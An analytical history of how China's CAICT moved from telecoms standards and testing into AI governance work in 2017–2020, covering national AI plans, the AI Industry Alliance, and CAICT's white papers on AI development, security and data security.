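# CAICT's move from telecoms into AI governance research, 2017 to 2020

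## CAICT before the 2017 AI plan, and what the plan asked for

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute in Beijing directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for industry, telecoms and much of the digital economy. For most of its history, CAICT worked on communications networks. It studied new technology, helped write technical standards, tested equipment and advised the ministry. Between 2017 and 2020 it extended this work to artificial intelligence, helping to run an industry alliance, publishing white papers, and working on AI tests, standards and an ethics pledge.

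The academy dates from 1957, when it was the Academy of Posts and Telecommunications under the ministry of that name. Its later names followed changes in the government above it. According to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain trade body, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and passed to MIIT, with a matching change of title, in 2008. (The Beijing government's *Academy of Telecommunications Technology* gives the same founding year and a similar early name for a different body, the academy behind the equipment maker Datang, so the two are easy to confuse.)

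In English the institute was long called CATR, the China Academy of Telecommunication Research. It was still using that name on 24 June 2014, when ICANN (2014), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, announced an agreement with it. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, called it CAICT, "previously CATR", in a press release about a partnership between the two, which Business Wire dates to 16 July 2015. The English name therefore changed between those dates, but the old Chinese name was still in use afterwards. *The Role of Communication Technologies in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a slide presentation dated 28 July 2015 by a CAICT researcher, Ge (2015), has the new English name on its first slide and the old Chinese name on its last.

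### How a telecoms academy worked

Ge introduced the academy as a "Think Tank for Government and Platform for Industry". It served both, and much of its work connecting them involved standards. The China Communications Standards Association, founded in 2002, is the only standards body for Chinese telecoms. In 2014 it completed 465 drafts, 379 of them industry standards. *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015), written at the Beijing office of the Japanese carrier NTT, describes the association's work as centred on CAICT, which it calls the country's only government-funded institution for telecoms research. CAICT also ran laboratories where companies could test whether their products met such standards. One of them, MTNet, tested chips, handsets and network equipment for every main mobile technology then in use, from GSM to 4G.

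CAICT used this method at full scale in the 5G trials. In 2013 MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) set up the IMT-2020 Promotion Group to organise China's work on 5G. IMT-2020 is the International Telecommunication Union's term for 5G. CAICT was the group's lead unit, according to its 2021 catalogue of products and services, *产品服务导册*. CAICT and the group also shared a deputy director, Wang Zhiqin, according to Microwave Journal.

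Qian (2016) laid out the timetable for the 5G trials in a set of slides. Technology trials would run from 2015 to 2018 and product trials from 2018 to 2020. The technology trials had three slightly overlapping steps. Companies tested key technologies from September 2015, whole technical schemes from June 2016, and complete systems from June 2017 to October 2018. Qian also listed support for a single global 5G standard among the trials' objectives.

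Companies took part by putting their equipment through the group's tests. Tomás (2018), in *Huawei completes key network trial for 5G in China*, reported that Huawei was the first vendor to pass the test of the core network, the part of a mobile system that manages connections and routes traffic behind the radio masts. The Promotion Group, which CAICT led, organised the test in CAICT's Beijing laboratory. More than 20 companies joined the third step, including the foreign suppliers Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Intel (RCR Wireless, 2018).

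Connected cars are a smaller example, but closer to AI. According to Ge, CAICT began systematic study of the subject in 2011. By 2015 it listed an MIIT action plan on connected vehicles among its policy work, chaired the relevant committee of the standards association, and led a working group on car-to-network radio whose core members included Huawei, ZTE and the carmaker FAW. It was also setting up a test bed for that technology and said it was "eager to lead or join" industry alliances. Two years later it would assemble nearly the same combination of ministry plan, standards committee, laboratory and alliance for AI.

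By 2018 the academy's work reached well beyond telecoms equipment. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy, lists several roles in cybersecurity. CAICT was one of the outside technical organisations certified to take part in the cybersecurity review, which vets network products and services under the Cybersecurity Law. Its experts had contributed to that law and sat on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards. CAICT also had its own Internet Law Research Center and was the MIIT body that helped oversee important industry alliances, such as the one for the industrial internet.

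"Quasi-regulatory" is a fair word for this. CAICT is a public research institution, not a government department, and its standards and test reports are not law, but a company that wants to sell network equipment in China has good reason to care about them. The profile also credits CAICT with "an outsized influence" on the sector, but gives no measure of it. According to CAICT's own catalogue, it led the support work for drafting 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents between 2013 and mid-2021. The catalogue also lists the State Council's AI plan and MIIT's AI action plan among the policies CAICT supported. It is aimed at customers, however, and "support" could mean anything from background research to writing a first draft. It also offers companies consulting, testing and certification in the fields where CAICT advises the state, so CAICT had services to sell whenever the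 government took up a new technology. CAICT presents this breadth as a strength and describes itself as the only body in China to cover the whole chain from research to industry promotion.

### The State Council's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan). It is mainly a plan for growth. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030.

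According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan also sets a governance goal for each of the three dates. By 2020, China should have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025, it should have an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030, this legal and ethical system should be more complete.

The detail is in Part V, among the "guarantee measures" that follow the industrial tasks. On law, the State Council called for research into civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system that would let the authorities trace a harm and hold someone accountable. It gave priority to self-driving vehicles and service robots because they were closest to wide use. On ethics, it wanted a framework for how people and machines work together and a code of conduct for those who design AI products. On standards,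 it named four principles (security, availability, interoperability and traceability) and covered topics from basic technical matters to privacy protection.

The longest of these passages describes a two-tier system of supervision. One tier holds designers accountable for what they build and the other monitors how people use it, so that oversight covers algorithm design, product development and the results of use. The authorities were to concentrate on AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on its effect on social ethics in the long term. The State Council also wanted to "promote AI industry and enterprise self-discipline" alongside state enforcement, including heavier penalties for data abuse, invasion of privacy and immoral conduct.

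The technical parts of the plan were probably the most attractive to an institute like CAICT. The plan calls for systematic testing methods and indicators, a test platform that works across different fields, security certification, and assessment of the key performance of AI products. An earlier chapter adds tools for evaluating the security of algorithms. All of this was close to what CAICT already did for telecoms equipment. The plan does not specify who should do this work. Part V gives no institute a task and sets no date for a particular law, code or test.

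The plan's English translation uses both "safety" and "security", sometimes for the same idea. In one chapter the aim is AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", and in another it is AI that stays "secure and controllable". Both words translate *anquan*, which covers harm from accidents and failures (safety in English) as well as harm from attackers or to the state (security). The rest of a compound usually shows which is meant. In CAICT's catalogue, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *anquan shengchan* is safety at work. "AI *anquan*" can mean either. It covers a faulty self-driving car, a stolen database and a threat to public order, so a Chinese institute can treat all three as one subject in the same document. Here, "AI security" translates the phrase in both senses, and "safety" refers only to accidents and failures.

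### Who was to carry it out

Part VI of the plan, on organisation, gives the Ministry of Science and Technology a larger role than MIIT. A leading small group for science and technology reform, a high-level committee that coordinates across departments, was to take overall charge. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the major research programmes "together with relevant departments" and house the office for implementing the plan. The section on leadership does not mention MIIT by name. A new advisory committee would advise on strategy, and the State Council also encouraged "all kinds of think tanks" to study AI.

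Other bodies also had claims to AI, though none had sole charge of it. The National Development and Reform Commission already shared the 5G group with the two ministries. CAICT's catalogue shows work for the Communist Party's central office for cyberspace affairs, as well as for the commission and the science ministry. TC260 had some control over security standards.

This helps to explain why MIIT wanted expertise of its own. The DigiChina profile describes CAICT's white papers on blockchain, AI and other new fields as partly an effort by the ministry "to assert a role" while "sometimes-competing centers of influence" were setting standards and strategy. This is an outside interpretation that no MIIT official is on record as confirming, but it fits the plan's division of labour. The State Council had left MIIT among the "relevant departments", but the ministry could still make itself hard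 to bypass if it had people who knew how to define a test or draft a standard.

### MIIT's action plan for 2018 to 2020

In December 2017, MIIT issued its own three-year action plan for the AI industry (the MIIT action plan). It turns part of the State Council's programme into targets for 2020, many of them numerical. The plan first covers eight kinds of product, then sensors, chips and open-source software, then "intelligent manufacturing", and finally the support systems that all of these need. The table gives some of the figures from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

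| Field | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Detection above 95% for common diseases; false negatives below 1%, false positives below 5% |
| Face recognition in complex scenes | Effective detection above 97%; correct recognition above 90% |
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy; above 92% at a distance of five metres |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Accuracy above 85% |
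| Consumer drones | Camera stabilisation precise to 0.005 degrees |
| Cloud chips for neural networks | 128 trillion operations a second, at more than 1 trillion per watt |
| Digital workshops | Operating costs and product development time each down by 20% |

Targets like these create work for testers, because an accuracy of 96% means little until someone has specified the recordings, accents and background noise. The medical figures do not fit together on a plain reading. A system that misses fewer than 1% of cases must catch more than 99% of them, so the separate 95% requirement is either redundant or a measure of something else. Translation accuracy has no single agreed definition.

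MIIT provided for this in the chapter on support systems, which called for a system of AI industry standards by 2020, covering common foundations, connectivity, security and privacy, and particular industries. The chapter also called for a "third-party pilot testing platform" to offer evaluation services, a scheme for evaluating how intelligent, reliable and safe key products were, and standard test data sets that companies could share. It does not reserve these tasks for CAICT, but few institutes had as much experience with them.

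The security provisions are narrower than those in the State Council's July plan. They call for the use of AI in cybersecurity, shared collections of known vulnerabilities and risks, and a platform for testing, exchanging threat information and responding to emergencies, with smart cars and smart homes as the leading examples. Most of this concerns protection against attack, and the July plan's wider concerns are mostly absent. There is one sentence on law, which calls for research on relevant policies and regulations, and nothing on ethics. An institute under MIIT that wanted to work on AI ethics would have to take its mandate from the State Council's plan.

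The ministry called for government, companies, industry alliances and think tanks to cooperate more closely, especially on research and standards. CAICT was a think tank with long experience of alliances, and it had been helping to run an AI alliance for two months when the action plan appeared.

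## The AI Industry Alliance and the first AI white papers, 2017 to 2018

More than 240 companies and institutes formed the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, or "the alliance") on 13 October 2017, twelve weeks after the State Council released the 2017 AI plan. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for Georgetown University, describes the founding as the plan's official launch. The idea of an alliance was older, however, as a three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI from May 2016 had already provided for central and local resources to help set one up. According to a policy list in CAICT's *2018 世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书* (World AI Industry Blue Book, 2018), four state bodies issued the 2016 plan: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates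 the internet. The same four would supervise the alliance.

Preparations also began before July 2017. Wang's *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a CAICT slide presentation from early 2018, reports several meetings "since June", including preparatory meetings for the alliance and its council. By then CAICT was already doing some AI work for its ministry. CAICT's Xu Guibao helped assemble Chinese experts for the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017, at the request of MIIT and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Xu also gave a talk there on China's AI policies. Tencent Cloud's web post *来自于ITU秘书长赵厚麟先生的感谢信* reproduces the ITU secretary-general's letter of thanks.

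On 21 June 2017 another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development, launched an alliance with a similar name to CAICT's, the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Alliance. China Daily's *China forms 1st AI alliance* (2017) put its membership at more than 200 enterprises, including Intel China, JD.com and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The alliance aimed to incubate 50 AI products and 40 firms within three years.

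The State Council published its plan a month later, in July. In DigiChina's translation, it encourages companies, research bodies and universities to "jointly establish the AI Industry and Technology Innovation Alliance of China". This repeated a call from the year before, and CAICT was already preparing an alliance, so the published plan cannot have started CAICT's turn to AI. An unpublished draft might have had some influence. CAICT says it supported work on the plan, so it may have known in June what the plan would contain. The published plan probably gave the existing project higher status and more urgency.

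Wang called the alliance "a necessity" for carrying out the 2016 plan. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at its founding about its role in implementing the 2017 plan, for which Li's ministry was mainly responsible.

### Who founded the alliance and who ran it

Accounts of the founding differ on who was in charge. Luong and Arnold say the four state bodies led a group of founding institutions, which included CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another MIIT institute. On the day of the founding, *China calls for AI alliance* (Cheng, 2017) reported that ministries and commissions "backed" the alliance and that institutes such as CAICT would lead it. Wang describes the four bodies as supervising, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. The institutes set up and ran the alliance with authority from the ministries.

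Wang's organisation chart shows a general meeting of members, a council, a steering committee, an expert committee and a secretariat. It does not show who staffed the secretariat or list its duties. The evidence that CAICT staffed it is good but indirect. The back page of the December 2018 white paper by CAICT and the alliance gives the same Beijing street address and fax number for both, but different telephone numbers. Wang also presented the slides on behalf of both organisations, with a CAICT e-mail address.

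In its first four months, the alliance held or co-hosted seven large meetings, including the AI forum at the World Internet Conference, a yearly event run by the Chinese authorities. It also held eight workshops on evaluating AI products, the first ten days after the alliance was founded. In December 2017 it held a meeting on the ITU's new group for machine learning in 5G and other future networks, a familiar subject for a telecoms academy.

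Ten working groups did the detailed work. One handled general business, and the others covered:

- policies and regulations
- standardisation and promotion
- academic work and intellectual property
- technology and industry
- links between industry, research and applications
- security
- evaluation and assessment
- international cooperation
- public education and social responsibility

The alliance therefore included governance from the beginning, although most of its groups existed to help the industry grow. Wang said the alliance's purpose was to serve enterprises and support government decisions, which is close to how CAICT had long described itself.

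### Members, money and state influence

Wang counted 241 members on 8 November 2017. Luong and Arnold took their list from the alliance's website on 26 March 2020, when the alliance claimed 630 members but named only 567. They suggest the gap may simply be bureaucratic, because the alliance was still accepting applications. Most of the growth was in the lowest tier.

| Tier | Members, November 2017 (Wang) | Members, March 2020 (Luong and Arnold) | Share held by state firms and government bodies, 2020 |
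|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-chairs | 14 | 28 | Nearly half |
| Council or board members | 140 | 189 | 19% |
| Ordinary members | 87 | 350 | 9% |
| Total | 241 | 567 | About 14% |

The last column depends on how Luong and Arnold sorted the members, which they did by hand using company websites, press coverage and commercial databases. They found 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. (Most of the remainder were duplicates.) They counted state-affiliated think tanks as government entities and state-owned enterprises as companies, but also marked the state-owned enterprises separately. They classed a firm as state-owned if the central government's asset commission oversaw it or if a database listed a state-affiliated shareholder. The shareholder test is loose, because a small stake could be enough, yet only 57 firms met either condition.

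By the study's estimates, 311 of the 511 companies had fewer than 50 employees. Only 158 worked solely on AI, while the rest ranged from Baidu and Alibaba to firms with hardly any AI business. The vice-chairs, by contrast, included China Mobile, the network equipment maker ZTE, China Electronics Corporation and the missile and aerospace group China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

The alliance also helped decide which young companies received public money. In 2018 iDeepWise, a deep learning company, won the alliance's medical AI competition. The prize, worth about $4 million in total, included 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold take this as evidence that the state uses the alliance to "pick winners" and distribute subsidies.

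The example supports the first half of that claim better than the second, because the alliance ran the selection but other public bodies supplied much of the money. The largest part of the prize came from a separate fund, and a state-sponsored industrial park supported the following year's medical contest. In 2019, an MIIT official similarly described the government and the alliance as a "matchmaker" between finance and companies. That role carries considerable power over a firm with 30 employees.

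The alliance described itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and companies did dominate its membership by number. But Luong and Arnold argue that the state was in control because it held so many of the top seats, and they infer that the alliance's activities reflected central government priorities. They cite a competition held with the aerospace group that promoted "military-civil integration". They also cite the alliance's argument that AI chip standards should come from authoritative third parties such as itself, because the industry would not recognise standards launched by private companies.

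Seats alone are weak evidence of control. The study has no record of votes or of disputes that the state side won, and it acknowledges that state firms do not follow every order from above. A state telecoms operator may want much the same from an AI alliance as a private one does. The chip example is also ambiguous, because a testing body has its own reasons to prefer third-party tests.

The alliance's structure is stronger evidence of who controlled it. Four state bodies supervised it, and its office was apparently in an MIIT institute's building. This probably gave the state the main say over the agenda, while companies supplied most of the members and much of the technical knowledge. It is hard to argue that companies were in charge, but there is also little evidence that ministries dictated the daily work.

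### A book on AI with Tencent

CAICT's early AI publications were mostly about the industry, but its Internet Law Research Center also edited a general book on AI with the research institute, AI laboratory and developer platform of the internet company Tencent. The English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has 32 chapters and first appeared online in October 2020. The Chinese original is older, but the text in its present form dates from the second half of 2017 at the earliest, because the chapter on law starts from the State Council's plan of 20 July that year.

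That chapter, Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021), treats the plan as a signal to the legal profession. Lawyers were to help with the laws and ethical norms that the plan called for, and to use AI themselves in "smart courts", where it would help to collect evidence, analyse cases and read documents. The plan's "AI + X" training, which combines AI with other subjects, also gave law a prominent place, and the editors expected legal education to change as a result.

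The law center was a natural partner because it already advised government departments on internet and telecoms legislation and brought officials and companies together. Working with Tencent gave the center access to a company that built AI systems, although Tencent also had an interest in how the state would regulate them.

### The World AI Industry Blue Book

The Blue Book of September 2018 was a more official publication. CAICT prepared it for the first World AI Conference in Shanghai, whose hosts included the four bodies that supervised the alliance. The American research firm Gartner supplied a separate second part. CAICT's part is a census of the industry, and CAICT said it would keep opinion in it to a minimum.

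The company count came from CAICT's own monitoring platform, which included any firm offering AI products, services or solutions. By mid-2018 it had recorded 4,998 companies worldwide, including 2,039 in the United States and 1,040 in mainland China. Beijing had 412, more than any other city. CAICT's intellectual property centre searched commercial databases and found that China accounted for 37.1% of patent applications, against 24.8% for the United States. China received 70% of the world's AI investment in 2017, or $27.7 billion out of $39.5 billion.

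Most of these figures measure quantity, and the same book includes less flattering ones. Microsoft, IBM and Google held the most patents. The United States had 41% of investment deals, more than China, so China's lead in total investment came from larger deals. Of the researchers who published in selected computer science venues, 47% worked in the United States and 11% in China. CAICT also wrote that most Chinese AI companies lacked original algorithms. Huanqiu's *2018世界人工智能发展蓝皮书:中国世界第二* (2018), a news report on the book, led with China's rank in companies, patents and science graduates.

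Governance hardly appears in CAICT's part. The policy tables list some relevant foreign documents, including European Parliament work on civil law for robots, a German ethics commission's report on automated driving, and design guidelines from the engineering association IEEE. CAICT gives their titles and dates but does not discuss what they propose. A chapter on cybersecurity covers the use of AI to defend networks.

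Gartner's part has an entry on "AI governance", where the term means something narrower than public regulation. Gartner defines it as how an organisation sets policies, assigns decisions and takes responsibility for risk when it uses AI. It advises corporate data managers to check sources for bias, make systems more transparent, and build in human supervision and "circuit breakers". Gong (2018), in *Hype vs reality*, reported from the conference that a Gartner executive thought many much-hyped AI functions were more than five years away.

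### The AI Development White Paper

CAICT and the alliance published their first joint white paper in two parts, one on technical architecture in September 2018 and one on industrial applications in December. The December paper divides the industry into three layers: the chips and software that support AI, the products built on them, and the uses of those products in fields such as medicine, finance and education. CAICT put the Chinese AI market at 23.74 billion yuan in 2017, up 67% from 2016, with computer vision the largest segment at 34.9%.

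Much of the paper lists companies and products, but it is fairly candid about their limits. Medical AI for patients was mostly still being trialled, and the products were too similar and often disappointed doctors. Many wearable devices met no real need. Speech recognition had reached 95% accuracy, but it worked only at close range, and background noise remained a problem.

This assessment gave little attention to governance, as its chapter on public security shows. Beijing police used face recognition on Tiananmen Square during the 2017 National Day holiday. According to CAICT and the alliance, the system raised more than 90 alerts and correctly identified more than 50 people. They contrasted this with London, where only two of 104 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's software were accurate. They judged success only by accuracy and did not ask who should be on a watch list, how long the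 police may keep the images, or what happens to a person the system wrongly identifies.

The paper discusses governance mainly in its recommendations, which fill the last three of its 47 pages. CAICT and the alliance called for research on privacy legislation, rules for the circulation of data, and early preparation for job losses. They also argued that developers cannot specify everything an AI system will do, because it learns and adapts, and cited a robot accident at a Volkswagen factory in 2015 and a Chinese service robot that injured someone in 2016. They attributed the danger to AI that was too weak to handle complicated situations. They dismissed fears that AI would become strong enough to threaten human survival, and saw no sign yet of "strong AI" with human-like intelligence. Not everyone in MIIT circles shared this view. Yang Xueshan, a former vice-minister and honorary adviser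 to the rival alliance of June 2017, had predicted that AI could do every human task by 2050.

The paper treats weakness as the problem and better engineering as the remedy, so it recommends improved technology, more training data and safety tests. These measures work well enough for a robot that hits a bystander. They are less help with face recognition, where a more accurate system may eliminate false matches but still leave open how far the police should use it. The argument also suited CAICT, since it made testing a large part of the remedy. The paper also proposes a system for assessing AI security from a product's design to its disposal, covering risks in data, algorithms and platforms. CAICT had covered those risks separately, in an AI Security White Paper published the same year.

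## The AI Security White Paper of 2018 and its successors

CAICT released its AI Security White Paper on 18 September 2018. Its Security Research Institute wrote the paper and used *anquan* in its broadest sense. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) translates the opening chapter and the recommendations into English. In these excerpts, CAICT attributes the danger to malicious use and to the immaturity of AI, whose algorithms were hard to explain and depended heavily on data.

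The project team defined AI security as three kinds of work: reducing these risks, promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system to keep AI's development secure. This definition makes the spread of AI a security goal, so making a face-recognition system harder to fool and selling it to more police forces both count as AI security work.

### Risks, uses and management

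CAICT divided the risks into six classes.

| Risk class | What CAICT put in it |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in networks and in the software frameworks for training models; malicious uses of AI that endanger whole networks |
| Data security | Bias in training data, tampering, leaks of private data |
| Algorithm security | Faults in design and decisions, "black-box" algorithms, defective models |
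| Information security | AI in the spread of information; the content that smart products carry |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, damage to ethics, physical injury |
| National security | Threats to the military and the political system from AI in warfare and public opinion |

The top four classes belong to cyberspace. CAICT argued that as AI merged with the rest of the economy, problems there would affect society and national politics more directly, so it added the other two classes. The classes therefore overlap. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian because of a defective model, the defect would be an algorithm risk and the injury would be a societal risk, in the same class as unemployment. An engineer testing the car and an official planning for job losses need quite different skills, and the scheme gives neither much help in deciding what to do first.

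CAICT also listed six uses of AI for security. Companies could use it to detect intrusions and malware. They could also use it to classify data and trace leaks. Censors could review large volumes of "harmful" online content faster. Security systems could give early warning of incidents, and banks and financial regulators could assess risk more accurately. The sixth use was monitoring public opinion online.

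The management part has six instruments: law and policy, standards, technical tools such as risk monitoring, security assessment, training, and a "controllable ecology". The last refers to the AI industry, where CAICT wanted more research on bottlenecks. Elsewhere it applied "secure and controllable" to sensors, chips and basic algorithms. In these passages, control mostly means that China should not depend on others for its technology, rather than that a person can stop a machine.

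### Public opinion on both sides

In CAICT's scheme, public opinion is both a danger and an area where AI can be used. Using AI to spread false political stories is an information security risk. If the stories turn people against the government, they also become a national security risk, because CAICT's definition of national security includes the security of the political system. The scheme's list of uses for AI includes ways to respond. AI helps censors find such stories, and it monitors public opinion to improve "social governance" and "ensure national security". CAICT also urged AI companies to work more closely with firms in the public security business, where AI was already helping with "public opinion management".

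The two translated chapters include no limit on this monitoring and no means of appeal if a censor's software removes a lawful post. CAICT proposed restraints on the use of personal data, but mainly for companies, "especially large Internet platforms". It took privacy, injury and unfair treatment seriously as harms to individuals. On public opinion, however, it was concerned with the state's security and treated the public mostly as something to monitor.

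CAICT took a similar approach to AI's reputation. It expected accidents with self-driving cars and robots because both were still experimental. After such accidents, it wanted publicity that would "reduce social anxiety" and give the industry a relaxed environment in which to develop.

### The eight recommendations

In the most concrete of the paper's eight recommendations, CAICT called for a single Personal Information Protection Law, drawing on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because China's rules on personal information were scattered. CAICT wanted the law to define personal information, protect users' right to know, strengthen the duties of those who process data and meet AI's "reasonable requirements" for data. Such a law came into force in November 2021, as CAICT recorded in its 2022 AI white paper, but the sequence alone does not show that the 2018 paper influenced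 it.

CAICT also wanted the law to settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Existing law did not clearly divide responsibility among those who design, make, sell and use AI systems. CAICT called for research and "forward-looking legislation" but did not propose a rule for dividing responsibility. On ethics, it recommended that government guide universities, institutes and companies in setting up research bodies and writing norms for designers and developers. It also recommended that regulators run pilots in recommendation systems, self-driving cars, service robots and smart homes, while giving new technology "space to mature".

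Standards and testing came next. Institutes, companies and third-party assessors would first write security standards for training algorithms and decision models. They would then build shared collections of test samples, testing tools and a pool of experts, and finally a public platform for testing and certification. CAICT was familiar with this approach from telecoms. The approach would also let an assessor help write the standards it later used to test products.

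Much of the rest is industrial policy. CAICT described Chinese AI as an "inverted triangle", heavy on applications and light on foundations, and wanted domestic technology to end the "stranglehold" at its base. It recommended that Chinese companies hire foreign experts or acquire teams from foreign firms with core technologies, and that universities cut places in subjects that lead to jobs AI could replace, to prevent "graduation into unemployment". The remaining proposals covered cooperation between AI and security companies, international exchange, and public education about scams and privacy.

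### Black boxes, human values and an arms race

CAICT treated unexplainable algorithms as a defect that research would fix. It listed them among the bottlenecks of deep learning, along with poor robustness and weak performance in uncertain environments, and proposed international research on all three. In the same passage, it looked forward to a move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence" but did not discuss whether more general systems might be harder to explain.

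In one sentence of its recommendation on ethics, CAICT called for efforts to "improve the consistency of AI with human values" and "avoid an AI arms race between countries". It did not specify whose values it meant or how a developer could check that a system followed them.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, cited the arms race clause as an appeal to the Chinese government. CNAS also reported that a senior scholar at a Chinese military think tank had privately supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. The scholar thought AI would be uniquely difficult to control in this way because it is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

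CAICT's clause was therefore not unique in Chinese policy circles, but it is a thin basis for an arms control position. CAICT did not specify any weapon to restrict or any means of checking compliance. Its closest proposals were for intergovernmental dialogue and for ethical standards that countries would generally observe. It also urged China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition" in AI. A country can compete in industry without joining an arms race, but sensors, chips and algorithms have both industrial and military uses, and CAICT proposed no way to separate the two.

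Neither translated chapter lists loss of human control among the risks. CAICT cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the 23 Asilomar AI principles of 2017 as signs of long-standing concern about security and ethics, but it attributed the risks to immature technology and malicious people, and called the technology "inherently neutral". That explanation barely covers the case of a capable system that pursues a harmful goal without anyone misusing it.

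The three chapters in between, which DigiChina did not translate, may discuss the subject. If they do, the discussion was not prominent enough for CAICT to include it in the summary of the 2018 scheme it published a year later. CAICT's December 2018 paper on AI applications had also dismissed fears for human survival.

### The AI Data Security White Paper

The summary opens the AI Data Security White Paper of August 2019, by the same institute, with support from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and NetEase. CAICT kept the division into risks, uses and management but now sorted the risks by AI's part in them:

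- **Risks to AI systems:** corrupted training data, abnormal inputs, the recovery of private data from models, and flaws in open-source frameworks.
- **Risks that AI causes:** excessive data collection, discrimination, misuse of data, AI-assisted theft, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).
- **Governance problems that AI worsens:** disputes over who owns data, and unlawful transfers of data across borders.

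The later scheme was more useful than the 2018 one, which put biased training data and leaked private data in the same class. Developers could use it to tell which problems to fix inside a model and which needed rules for the people using it.

CAICT described three main attacks on AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker slips false or malicious samples into the training data so that the model learns, for example, to mark a harmful file as safe. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small for people to notice that cause a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In model theft, an attacker queries a public service many times, uses the answers to build a close copy of its model, and may then recover private data from the copy.

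CAICT covered accidents as well as attacks. It cited a fatal crash in which Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky. The system's training had not prepared it for that situation, and nobody had tampered with the input.

CAICT illustrated the harms that AI causes with recent cases, several of them Chinese. In February 2019 the face-recognition company SenseNets leaked 6.8 million records on more than 2.5 million people, including identity card details and locations. Didi and Ctrip faced complaints that they set prices according to each customer's profile. In a 2017 criminal case in Zhejiang, hackers used AI to read the image puzzles that keep bots out of websites. Their service was right more than 95% of the time and handled 25.9 billion requests in the three months before police closed it.

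CAICT again treated public opinion as a security matter, and explained more fully how the harm arises. Recommendation software can show people only what they already like, which divides social groups and, in CAICT's view, may threaten stability. CAICT also blamed Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook data, for influencing the American election and Britain's vote to leave the European Union. It treated that influence as established, although it is much easier to show that voters were targeted than that their votes changed as a result. It also warned that hostile forces at home or abroad could use deepfakes of political leaders to cause unrest.

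The recommendations, now seven, give the state a stronger role in enforcement. CAICT wanted inspections and penalties for excessive data collection, discrimination and data misuse, and a legal system of accountability and remedies. It also wanted faster work on standards, which CESI covered two months later in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019). CAICT thought that ethical principles, including the alliance's draft joint pledge, were still too new to have gained a social consensus. It also admitted that China had concentrated on using AI for security, while research on preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind.

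### CAICT's own detectors

CAICT was itself using AI for security. It had trained models on its own library of samples to recognise illegal content, such as pornography, terrorism and violence, and had built systems to detect internet fraud.

| What CAICT's systems detected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Above 97% |
| Fraudulent websites | 95% |
| Fraudulent accounts | 90% |
| Counterfeit apps | 92% |

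CAICT said the content detector was 17% more accurate than traditional methods and 110 times as fast. It called this an initial capability and did not say who used the system. CAICT was acting as an operator as well as an analyst, since it was reporting on its own tools in a paper that recommended wider use of such technology.

The figures are hard to interpret because CAICT gave no test set or rate of false alarms. If one post in 1,000 is illegal and a detector judges 97% of both legal and illegal posts correctly, then out of a million posts it would catch 970 of the 1,000 illegal ones but also flag 29,970 legal ones. Only about 3% of the flagged posts would be illegal. CAICT may have used "accuracy" to mean the share of flagged posts that were illegal. In that case 97% is a much better result, but the number of illegal posts the detector missed is unknown.

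Judging whether a claim is true is harder than recognising pornography. CAICT reported that Alibaba's rumour detector reached 81% accuracy in certain settings, which still meant it was wrong almost one time in five. For a state that wants to use AI on political information, this figure is probably more relevant than accuracy at detecting pornography.

### The AI Security Framework

CAICT released the AI Security Framework on 9 December 2020. The Security Research Institute again led the work, this time under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. Its partners were the AI security company RealAI, Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The framework was written for companies that build and run AI systems, whereas the earlier papers had mostly advised the state. It has four parts: goals, capabilities, technologies and management.

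The framework also narrowed the subject to risks arising from the infrastructure and design of AI systems, and to the uncontrolled behaviour that can result. It treated misuse as mainly a matter for law and industry regulators. CAICT did not keep strictly to this scope, since the framework has a long passage on detecting deepfakes, but most of the public opinion problem now fell outside its main focus.

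CAICT located the risks using a draft international standard that divides an AI system's life into eight stages. At the start, a company may choose a purpose that breaks the law or violates social ethics. Design introduces technical weaknesses and mistakes, and inadequate testing may leave them in place. Attacks and misuse become the main concern once the system is running. When the system is retired, incomplete deletion can expose personal data.

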